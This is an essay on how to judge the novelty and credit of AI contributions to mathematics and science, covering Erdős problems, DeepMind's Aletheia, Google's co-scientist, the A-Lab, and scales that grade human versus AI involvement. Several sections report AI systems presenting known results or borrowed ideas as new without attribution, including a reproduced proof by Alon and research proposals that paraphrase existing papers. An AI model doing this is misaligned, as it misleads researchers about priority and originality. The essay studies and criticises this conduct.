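A month later, OpenAI's own report, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), was more careful. Its chapter on literature search listed the ten problems as ones whose published solutions GPT-5 had located. GPT-5 had also found partial progress on ten others.

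Some of these searches were hard. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first try from a screenshot of the problem's web page. The paper that settles problem 515 uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The answer to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.

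Retrieval can also involve some reasoning. Problem 750 asks about large sets of points in a network with no links between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper about a slightly different object, a large part of the network that splits into two groups with no links inside either group. It then pointed out that the larger group was the kind of set Erdős wanted, an easy step but one that no ordinary search engine would have supplied.

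The report also describes a result that looked new at first. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of code needs to exclude a family of patterns on n points. A simple argument shows that about n checks are enough. GPT-5 kept answering that n was also the minimum and gave several faulty proofs. When the researchers challenged it, it produced an elegant proof that at least n/2 are necessary. The researchers then showed that n/2 are enough, which settled a question they had wondered about for years.

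They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly Alon's. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro the same question in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper. A log of the original conversation would have looked like a discovery, with false starts, an objection and then a breakthrough. GPT-5 probably learned the proof in training, but it could conceivably have found the same argument independently, since the argument rests on a classical theorem.

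### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

From December 2 to 9, 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the failures. Aletheia's checker passed 212 answers. The team could mark 200 of them as right or wrong, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 correctly answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 correctly answered the problem he had intended.

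The hardest part was finding out whether those answers already existed. At one point the team thought nine of its solutions were new, but that number fell to five as the literature search continued.

| What the team concluded | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia gave the first known solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| Aletheia gave the first known answer to one part of the problem | 654, 935, 1040 | 3 |
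| Aletheia gave a correct answer, and people later found an earlier one | 397, 659, 1089 | 3 |
| Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

The paper dated February 2, 2026 reports five new solutions and eight old ones, while Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports four and nine. Feng and colleagues described their classification as an upper bound on novelty, so one problem may since have been reclassified from new to old.

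The team's experts thought none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself. The answer to problem 652, for example, follows immediately from published results. The experts were more impressed by Aletheia's solution to problem 1051, which used a classical idea but did not obviously follow any earlier human proof.

Other people announced some of the same answers while the team was still checking. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a GPT-5.2 solution to problem 333 and said he believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered it in a 1977 paper with Donald Newman. Aletheia had already found that paper, which appeared before Erdős published the question.

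Problem 397 took longer to trace. It concerns the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, written C(2m, m). Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of such numbers to be equal when all the values of m are different. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many. The smallest case is

C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49).

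GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the startup Harmonic, later found the same solution. The problem then turned out to be nearly identical to one from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Liu (2026) identifies it in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* as the third problem on the first day. Aletheia's log shows no sign of copying, but competition problems circulate widely online, so the model may well have seen this one in training.

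Whether Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 659 is new depends on one shape. Erdős asked for a set of points with few different distances overall but at least three among any four points. Aletheia chose its points from a regular grid and then had to rule out six four-point shapes that have only two distances. Adam Sheffer had given essentially the same construction in a 2014 blog post but had not discussed one of the shapes, a regular pentagon with one corner missing. Aletheia ruled it out in one sentence by noting that the ratio of two squared distances in its grid is always rational, while the ratio of that shape's two squared distances is irrational.

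Feng and colleagues count this as a rediscovery. But Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) presents a similar AI-assisted proof by a student, Grayzel, as the solution to the problem. Terence Tao and other reviewers accepted that excluding the last shape was new, but noted that the AI may have drawn on previous attempts. Both descriptions are defensible because the missing step was new but very small.

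Problem 1089 is the most suspicious of the three. Its answer is in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper by two mathematicians who seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. That paper never appears in Aletheia's log, but its sequel appears many times. Feng and colleagues think the solution is very likely "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without attribution.

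### Problem 728 and known methods

Barreto had more success in January 2026 with problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that a forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none.

The method, however, was close to one Carl Pomerance had used on related questions. When forum members wrote to him, Pomerance replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument, and he soon wrote up a version slightly stronger than a general theorem Sothanaphan had extracted from the AI's proof. Problem 728 is a good example of a known method applied to an open question, so the AI's proof has priority for the answer, but Pomerance deserves much of the credit for the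 approach.

The age of such a problem is poor evidence of its difficulty. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that many of the easier Erdős problems have never been seriously studied, so one may have stayed open for fifty years without anyone trying hard to solve it. Feng and colleagues write that human results rarely turn out to duplicate old ones in this way. They suspect that AI results often do because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column after October 2025, mostly through literature search.

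### A hypothesis about bacteria

Laboratory scientists can sometimes run a cleaner test by asking an AI system a question whose answer they have found but not yet published. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London did this with Google's AI co-scientist, a system announced in February 2025 whose agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses.

The question was about cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria by exploiting phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage particle has a head that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to the next host. Cf-PICIs make their own heads but have to take their tails from phages. A given tail can usually attach to only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in very different species. Penadés's team had spent years on this puzzle and found that the heads can join with tails from phages that infect different species,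 which lets the DNA enter new hosts.

The co-scientist returned several hypotheses after two days, and the one it ranked first matched the team's answer. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not. News stories reported that an AI system had solved a problem in two days that had taken scientists years.

But the title of a 2023 paper by the same team said that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that this paper was among the co-scientist's inputs. When the team wrote it, they thought the elements took tails only from phages in the same cell. The missing step was to see that the elements could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together.

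Given that paper, the step looks fairly short. If the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, and the element borrows its tail, then an element found in many species probably borrows many kinds of tail. Still, the team missed this for some time, perhaps because they had assumed a restriction that the co-scientist did not apply. The system also ranked the right hypothesis first, so the researchers did not have to use their knowledge of the answer to pick it out.

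The AI is therefore best described as having independently worked out a known result after being given most of the materials. This is better evidence of ability than any of the ten literature finds, but weaker than the headlines suggested. Priority stays with Penadés's team, who also did the experiments, without which the hypothesis would have been one of several plausible guesses.

### Were the A-Lab's materials new?

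In chemistry, it can also be hard to establish what the system made. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix and heat powders to make inorganic materials. Software chose recipes for compounds that computer calculations had predicted would be stable, and machine-learning models identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted.

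Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues examined each product and concluded in 2024 that none was a new material. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray data was unreliable. They also thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

The predicted compounds were ordered, meaning that each element had its own positions in the crystal. In a disordered material, two elements share the same positions more or less at random. The ordered and disordered forms can have the same chemical formula and produce very similar X-ray patterns. If the A-Lab made the disordered form, it misidentified a known material as a new one.

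Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That defense supports the claim of autonomy, since the robots chose recipes and carried out syntheses with little help, but it doesn't support the claim that the materials were new. The critics' argument is convincing on this point because whoever announces a new material has to show that it is new, and X-ray patterns that fit a known material equally well can't show that.

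The dispute also differs from the Erdős cases in that a literature search could have succeeded only after somebody had correctly identified the sample. Searching for the predicted ordered structure would have found nothing, because nobody had made it.

### Borrowed ideas in research proposals

Mathematicians can compare two exact statements, but the novelty of a research proposal is harder to judge because the proposal can use an old method under a new name. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had more than a hundred researchers in language processing write or review research ideas, and the reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas.

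In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi repeated part of the exercise with a different instruction. They gave 50 AI-written research documents to 13 experts and asked them to look for the sources of the ideas. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. The documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors mostly failed to catch the borrowing because it was in the ideas, not the wording.

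Most of the remaining documents resembled earlier work to some degree, and only a few appeared completely new. This casts doubt on novelty ratings from reviewers who have limited time for each proposal and no particular reason to suspect copying, because reviewers tend to call an idea new when they don't recognize it.

The 24% figure may be too high, since experts told to look for plagiarism might see more of it than other readers would, although the check with the original authors guards against this. Showing that AI systems borrow more than people do would also require experts to search human proposals in the same way. Still, the study shows that readers can't rely on an AI-written proposal to cite the work it came from.

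### Searching the literature

A literature search can prove that a result is old, but finding nothing only makes it more likely that the result is new. After GPT-5's success with the Erdős problems, Bloom, Tao and others began to post the searches that had found nothing. Bubeck and colleagues call such a search a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists.

The certificate's reliability depends on where the answer might be. Language models are good at finding results written in unfamiliar vocabulary or foreign languages, as they showed on problems 515 and 1043. They are less useful for finding results that somebody proved but never published. Feng and colleagues find it highly plausible that people had already discovered all the AI-generated Erdős solutions not yet found in print, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems. As searches improve, some results that now count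 as new will turn out to be old, but the reverse will be rare.

Software can also compare proof techniques. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a test called PriorProof, which checks whether a proof's techniques appear in a dated collection of formal proofs. They warn that a technique missing from the collection may still be old. The warning matters because very little of the mathematical literature exists in formal languages such as Lean.

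Even people who set out to test rediscovery can be wrong about whether a problem has already been solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems that comes with a rediscovery benchmark, dropped one item after a review found the answer in the existing literature. It also moved four problems from the open list to the rediscovery list because somebody had solved them in 2026.

Searching a system's log also helps. Feng's team, for instance, confirmed that Aletheia had not opened Sheffer's blog post while working on problem 659, though this does not rule out recall from training.

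### Training cut-off dates

Another test is to ask an older model, without web access, for a result that appeared after its training data ended.

Sébastien Bubeck tested GPT-5 on a paper about gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper is about how large the steps can be if each drop in height must be no bigger than the one before. The limit depends on L, a measure of how quickly the slope can change. The first version of the paper proved that steps up to 1/L always work and that steps above 1.75/L can fail. A second version proved that all steps up to 1.75/L work.

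Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the result. In under 18 minutes, it proved that steps up to 1.5/L work, which covers two thirds of the gap. Bubeck checked that it had not searched the web, and its proof was quite different from the one in the second version, which is strong evidence that it derived the result itself. Bubeck estimated that some experts could have done the same in hours and most in a few days. OpenAI's internal models later reached 1.75/L without being given the paper, though that is weaker evidence unless their training data also ended before the paper came out.

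Whoever runs the test still knows the answer, which can affect more than the wording of the prompt. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. Lupsasca had recently found them, in work that the model could not access. GPT-5 Pro wrongly answered that there were none. Lupsasca then started again with an easier version of the equation, without the black hole, and after solving that, the model found all the symmetries of the original. The model seems to have done the calculation itself. But Lupsasca could tell that the first answer was wrong because the symmetries were already known to exist. A researcher with an open question might have accepted that answer and stopped.

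The dates can mislead because a result may circulate in talks, drafts or online discussions before the paper appears, and a developer may continue to train a model after the stated cut-off. More fundamentally, the method works only for results whose history is known. If a model answers an open question, nobody can check whether the answer is later than the training data, because an earlier answer might exist in any source, such as a school competition from 2012.

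### Models trained only on older text

A more ambitious test is to train a model only on text from before a famous discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Hassabis has suggested testing whether a model with no knowledge later than 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Yang's proposal to delete a result from a trained model has the same goal, but it requires finding and removing every trace of the result.

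In an early experiment along these lines in 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a much simpler kind of model on the abstracts of materials science papers. It represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. They then looked for materials that nobody had studied as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity, but whose names had numbers close to those for the word "thermoelectric". They repeated this using only abstracts published before various past years. On average, a material among the top 50 suggestions was about eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as a thermoelectric within the next five years.

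The model had no access to the later papers, so it can't have retrieved them. But it predicted what scientists would decide to study, which is easier than explaining why a material works or showing that it does. Its suggestions also came from patterns in what people had already written, much as the co-scientist's hypothesis did.

The test is harder to apply to large language models. Much less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a failure might just mean that the model was too weak. A success would also be open to doubt, because later editions, modern introductions and wrongly dated scans can add newer knowledge to collections of old text. Whoever runs the test also knows which question turned out to be worth asking. If they ask the model for a new theory of gravity, they have already decided that one is needed, which Einstein had to decide for himself.

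The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that doesn't depend on dates. A theorem prover would be given only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a result about the sizes of certain whole-number sequences, and would have to decide whether it is true without outside data or theory. Jiang and colleagues note that Sarnak's article reports no such experiment. The known proof relies on a large body of geometry developed long after Ramanujan, so a success would be hard to explain as the application of a standard method. A failure would show less, since no person has done this under those conditions either.

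### Human discoveries also recombine known ideas

Defenders of AI often reply that people recombine known ideas too, and history offers many examples. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which causes poor circulation in the fingers and toes, tend to have thicker blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. Swanson deserves credit for the hypothesis even though every fact behind it was already in print. If Penadés's team had not reached its hypothesis first, it would be inconsistent to deny the co-scientist credit for the same kind of step.

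The unit distance disproof also used old ideas, but specialists regard its method as new because nobody had successfully applied them to that problem before. The difference between applying a known method and introducing a new idea is therefore one of degree. It depends on how distant the known ideas were from the problem and how hard it was to see that they applied. Pomerance could see almost at once how to extend his own work to problem 728, which suggests that his work was already close to that problem.

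But the reply doesn't help with results that were already known. A person who proves an old theorem again gets no priority for it, however original the work felt, and the same rule is fair for a machine.

It doesn't excuse missing attribution either. People also borrow unconsciously, and others still hold them responsible. In 1976 an American judge ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of an older song in "My Sweet Lord", and Harrison had to pay damages. A language model has learned from far more work than any songwriter has, and its users often can't recognize what it has borrowed. Guruswami and Gopalan had wondered about their coding question for years but did not recognize Alon's proof. Feng and colleagues argue that people should write mathematics papers even when an AI system has produced all the mathematics, partly because somebody has to be responsible for the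 attributions. Answers to First Proof, a series of research problems that mathematicians set for AI systems, now receive separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution.

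## How are degrees of human and AI involvement graded?

Several groups have published scales for how people and AI systems divided the work behind an answer. These differ from scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, which describe the finished answer. Some scales give one overall level, like the levels of driving automation for cars, and others grade each stage of the research separately. The same result can rank near the bottom of one scale and at the top of another.

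### A grade for every stage

Tian and Narayanan give each of their four stages a letter and a number, and split checking into two parts. These grades describe how a task was done, whereas CRediT, the list of contributor roles that many journals use, records who did it.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question (F) | People supplied it | AI refined it enough to change the direction | AI originated it from broad guidance | |
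| Solving (S) | Direct prompting | Interactive collaboration | Harness or agents | |
| Checking the reasoning (A) | No complete check | Authors or collaborators checked it all | An independent expert checked it | Lean or a similar program checked it |
| Checking the computation (N) | The proof needs none | Ordinary numerical evidence | Exact or rigorously bounded calculation | Someone repeated it independently or verified it formally |
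| Writing up (T) | AI wrote the final text | Authors revised an AI text | People built the explanation | |

A higher F means that the AI did more, while a higher T means that people did more. A and N measure how thorough the checking was. The S grades describe how the model was used and aren't a ranking. In S-0, a person sends the problem and perhaps a brief follow-up. In S-1, people and the model exchange ideas, and the people catch errors and choose directions. In S-2, software runs the model in a loop with tools, tests or other agents. This covers anything from one model and a scoring program to the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem. Adding up the grades would be meaningless, because a mathematician may do most of the thinking in S-1 and almost none in S-0.

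F-2 requires the model to identify the question and explain why it is new and important before anyone selects it. Restating a person's question or producing a close variant of it does not qualify.

The separate grades for checking matter when a computer has verified only part of a proof. Papailiopoulos, for example, used coding agents to work out the capacity of the binary deletion channel, a model of communication in which bits go missing at random, to within a hundredth of a bit. Certified calculations support the numbers in the proof, so that part earns N-2. But the agents had audited one another, and Papailiopoulos wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan therefore infer A-0 for the reasoning that connects the numbers to the theorem. They judge a result by its weakest necessary part, so they treat this result as provisional.

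They graded 24 results in information theory, putting an asterisk on any grade they had to infer and a dash where the authors disclosed too little. All 24 have F-0. For solving, 11 have a dash and 5 have an asterisk, so the authors clearly described how they worked with the AI in only a third of the cases. For instance, one paper reports that GPT-5.5 Pro found the counterexample, but readers can't tell whether that took one prompt or a week of discussion. Involvement in the write-up is even less clear, with an asterisk on 11 of the 18 grades.

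Parts of the same paper can also need separate grades. AI systems proved the Courtade–Kumar conjecture under Mahdavifar and Beirami's high-level direction. The conjecture concerns how much a single bit computed from a message can reveal about a noisy copy of it. The paper also extends the question to several bits, and for this extension Mahdavifar and Beirami chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence themselves. Tian and Narayanan infer T-0 for the proof and T-2 for the extension.

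### Google DeepMind's levels and interaction cards

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, grade each result twice, once for autonomy and once for mathematical significance. They devised the scale while working on Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that had tried 700 Erdős problems. It has three levels of autonomy:

- H, primarily human. People produced the core mathematics, and the AI did at most minor work, such as a literature search or a routine proof that the authors could have written.
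- C, collaboration. Both sides contributed something essential.
- A, essentially autonomous. The AI generated the core mathematics without any essential human intervention.

Significance runs from Level 0, for results on par with a student exercise or contest problem, to Level 4, for a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Level 1 is a new result too minor for a research paper. Level 2 is publishable in a reputable journal, and Level 3 in one of the top five journals. Level 2 is deliberately wide because it covers most papers by professional mathematicians. Feng and colleagues warn that a grade of A2 therefore does not mean that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

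They gave A2 to only one of their own results, a paper on constants called eigenweights in arithmetic geometry. Erdős problem 1051 got A1, and problems 652, 654 and 1040 got A0. Such grades can be unstable. The team counted problem 935 as partly new in their earlier report, but the March version of this paper lists it as a rediscovery, which accounts for the four new solutions and nine old ones that Quanta Magazine reported. In another passage of the same version, the team still grades it A0.

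Level H depends on whether the authors could have done the AI's part themselves, and one of Feng and colleagues' own grades is questionable on that basis. Carlo Pagano had proved a bound that a group of computer scientists needed for an algorithm, and several colleagues proved the same bound in other ways. Aletheia then found a better bound than any person or other AI system had, and the authors used it. Feng and colleagues still graded the paper H, reasoning that the AI's part was small and the authors could have supplied it themselves. The AI's part may have been small, but several mathematicians had worked on the bound without getting that far. Feng and colleagues would also give H to a paper whose key idea came to a mathematician while talking to a model, even if the research might never have happened otherwise. Under King's test, which is whether a discovery would have happened without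 the AI, that model could get substantial credit.

The scale comes with human-AI interaction cards, which list in order what each side did and link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the eigenweights paper has six entries. A person asked for the eigenweights of one family of groups, then a second and a third, and Aletheia gave a fully correct solution each time. The paper calls this work free of human intervention, which is fair for the mathematics, although a person decided after each answer what to ask next.

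Another card records who supplied the strategy, which a single letter would miss. A model proved an inequality about networks that Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo had asked for. When they asked for a harder version, Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas, and the two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs. The AI supplied the strategy and people carried it out, the reverse of the usual arrangement, but both arrangements would get a C. Cards can also contain mistakes. This one lists Gemini 3 Deep Think for the first step, while the text of the paper lists Gemini 2.5.

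Feng and colleagues suggest that anyone who reports a C or A result should at least publish the prompts and outputs that contain the essential ideas. Mathematicians, like companies, have a reason to exaggerate how much a model helped, since they get more publicity if they do. First Proof shows why disclosure matters. Google DeepMind's team pasted in the ten questions unchanged and passed the answers through a filter fixed in advance. OpenAI's researchers solved five of the same questions with human guidance that they did not describe, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those solutions deserve an A or a C.

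### Levels for ways of working

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide for researchers, sorts working arrangements into five levels, regardless of the results they produce.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, Consultant | Answers specific questions in a chatbot | Asks and evaluates |
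| 2, Typist | Writes code or text without running it | Thinks, reviews and decides |
| 3, Collaborator | Carries out a task, running and revising its own code | Reviews each output and assigns the next task |
| 4, Research associate | Runs a series of experiments under a research plan | Steers and audits |

The main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is who decides the next step. At Level 4, the agent doesn't wait for instructions between experiments, and the longest session Zimmer and colleagues report lasted more than 20 hours. But the researcher still provides an idea and a plan, often including approaches that have failed and directions that seem promising. The scale has no level at which the AI chooses the question. One project can use several levels at once.

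Two other scales divide the levels differently. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has levels from L0 to L4 based on who controls the workflow, carries it out and validates the results. At L2, an AI system can carry out long stretches of research, but people decide whether to accept its findings. The scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open AI model for mathematics and search, goes up to L5. An L4 system plans and works alone within objectives set by people, and an L5 system also chooses the objectives.

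*ZGCM-1* grades its own project task by task. It rates experimentation and deployment at L4 but the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm at only L2, with no design task above L3. These are self-assessments, but they are a good argument against giving a whole project one level, because an average of L3 would describe neither kind of work.

### One prompt, five verdicts

The scales disagree most about Erdős problem 1196. It concerns primitive sets of whole numbers, in which no number divides another. Each number n in the set adds 1/(n log n) to the set's score. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved an upper bound of about 1.399.

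In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a 60-year-old Erdős problem. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price knew nothing of the problem's history and was just trying Erdős problems on an idle Monday afternoon. A reader posted a copy of the prompt in the forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The prompt included an instruction not to search the internet, a request for a full proof or disproof, and two mentions of novelty and creativity, but no mathematical hints. The model returned a proof after 80 minutes.

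The proof can be pictured as a random walk that starts at a large number and keeps dividing. From 12, the walk moves to 6, 3 or 4, with probabilities of about 28%, 28% and 44%. Every number on the path divides the ones before it, so the path can meet a primitive set at most once, which limits the set's score. Earlier researchers had in effect used a walk that always divides by the largest prime factor, which gives too high a limit. Terence Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had tried the problem had made "a slight wrong turn at move one". Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, say that GPT-5.4 Pro's output suggested the new method.

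People did a good deal of work after the AI produced the proof. Price sent the output to Kevin Barreto, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened it, and the company Math Inc. used its own AI system to formalize a version in Lean. In a blog post also called *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Tao (2026) distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. AI tools made the first two very fast in this case, but experts still had to work slowly to fit the proof into the literature.

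| Scale | Grade for the first proof of problem 1196 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and Narayanan | F-0, S-0, A-3, T-2 | Old question, one prompt, Lean check, human write-up |
| Feng and colleagues | A | The model generated the core mathematics |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Level 1 | A person asked a chatbot and others evaluated the reply |
| *AutoResearch AI* | L2 | The model did the work and people decided whether to accept it |
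| *ZGCM-1* | L4 | The model worked alone on a goal that people had set |

The sharpest conflict is between Google DeepMind's highest level of autonomy and Level 1 in *The Agentic Researcher*, the lowest level that involves any AI. Google DeepMind's level depends on who produced the mathematics, while Level 1 depends on what kind of tool the person used and how. Zimmer and colleagues write that at Level 1 "the core intellectual work remains with the researcher". That fits someone who asks a chatbot to explain a concept, but it is plainly wrong for Price. Their scale assumes that a simpler tool does a smaller share of the work, which is no longer true once a chatbot can work on a research problem for over an hour.

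The grade also depends on how much of the work is being graded. The finished paper has eight authors, including Price, and six main theorems. A second autonomous run proved another of the six. For the primitive set conjecture, which Lichtman had already proved with a longer argument, Alexeev and colleagues credit people with choosing the walk and suggesting two of the lemmas, while GPT-5.4 Pro assisted with the rest. The paper as a whole therefore gets a C, even though its most famous theorem would get an A.

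It also isn't always clear where S-0 ends. Price says a different Erdős problem took more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's time. If those messages contained little more than "continue", they were more than a brief follow-up but less than a collaboration in the sense of S-1. Sumner's messages during the zeta zeros work are hard to classify for the same reason.

### Four more cases

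In the unit distance case, people did most of their work after the proof existed, when outside mathematicians checked it and Alon and colleagues simplified and generalized it. The grade for solving has to depend largely on OpenAI's own account. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI did not release the model's original output, only a rewritten summary of its reasoning and a proof that mathematicians had rewritten. This is less disclosure than Feng and colleagues suggest for a grade of A. But Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who saw the result early, calls it "produced autonomously", as quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

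The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial rules that move every point of a space to another point. Each rule has a determinant that measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can undo the first. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) states in one sentence that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced an explicit counterexample in three dimensions. A reader can give F-0 because people had posed the conjecture decades earlier, but can't tell from that sentence whether anyone steered the search. Checking is easier to grade because a computer algebra program can calculate the determinant exactly and confirm, for instance, that two different points end up in the same place. This would earn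 N-2 whoever found the example.

In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The assumptions were that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between every pair of n places takes about n³. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it. If they had no part in generating the model's proof, their reading of it counts as an independent check, graded A-2. Their reading counts only as A-1 for their own paper, because they wrote it. The autonomy grade might also differ, with an A for the model's proof and a C for the stronger published result.

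Robin is a system of several AI agents from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory. In 2025, FutureHouse researchers used it to look for a treatment for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, which damages eyesight. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the laboratory experiments. Robin analyzed the data, proposed further experiments and picked out ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for another eye disease.

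| Result | Question | Solving | Checking | Write-up | Autonomy (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | F-0 | S-0* | A-2 | T-2 | A* |
| Jacobian counterexample, as Wang and colleagues describe it | F-0 | — | N-2* | — | — |
| 3SUM and shortest paths, published version | F-0 | — | A-1* | T-2* | C* |
| Robin's drug candidate | F-1 | S-2 | No suitable grade | T-2* | A* or C* |

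The asterisks and dashes mean the same as in Tian and Narayanan's table. For example, the S-0 for the unit distance disproof is inferred from OpenAI's statement that the model had no special scaffolding for searching through proofs.

Robin fits the scales badly because they were designed with mathematics or computing in mind. Grades A-0 to A-3 are for proofs, and a laboratory result needs other evidence, such as replication by a second laboratory. Robin's autonomy is equally hard to grade. Someone who sees the experiments as carrying out Robin's instructions would choose A, while someone who sees them as an essential part of the discovery would choose C. On the scale in *The Agentic Researcher*, Robin reverses the roles in Level 3, because the system assigned many of the tasks and people carried them out.

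The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November 2026, would get the highest grade for significance on any reasonable reading. But "proved with AI" supports only one grade for involvement, F-0, since Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. The phrase would be equally true if someone had entered a single prompt or if experts had spent a year steering a model towards the proof. Grading the rest requires knowing who proposed the approach, who rejected the failed attempts and who checked the final argument.

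### Why good solvers still get F-0

A system can do nearly all of the solving and still have no part in choosing the question. This pattern partly reflects which results attract attention. An AI result makes news by settling a famous problem, and a problem becomes famous because people have asked it for years. The best-known successes would therefore be graded F-0 even if AI systems were excellent at finding questions. Tian and Narayanan's 24 cases have a similar bias, since many settle conjectures that people had already published.

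Solving is also easier to hand over to AI because a proof can be tested. An agent can try hundreds of approaches overnight, and Lean or a checking program can reject the bad ones. No program can test whether a question is worth asking. Moradifam accepts that AI may help identify promising questions, but argues that whether a question is interesting or deep depends on taste, experience and the culture of the field. A question can seem pointless for years before someone finds a use for it, so even experts give slow and unreliable feedback on the questions a system chooses.

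F-0 covers very different amounts of human work, though. Thomas Bloom's website listed 1,179 Erdős problems in early 2026, and about 41% of them had solutions. Price could pick one without understanding it, and a short script could have done the same. The eigenweights question, also graded F-0, came out of a theory that Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had been developing, and probably nobody outside that work would have known to ask it. The grade records where the question came from, but indicates little about how much the person using the AI contributed.

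AI systems sometimes help shape the question. After Aletheia solved problem 1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums are irrational, mathematicians proved a more general version and asked Gemini Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". The model proposed one with an informal argument. The mathematicians extended that statement, proved it rigorously and found examples showing that they could not improve it further. Feng and colleagues gave the resulting paper a C2, which doesn't show that the AI helped decide what to prove. On Tian and Narayanan's scale, this contribution could count as F-1, although a strict grader might call the proposal a close variant and grade it F-0.

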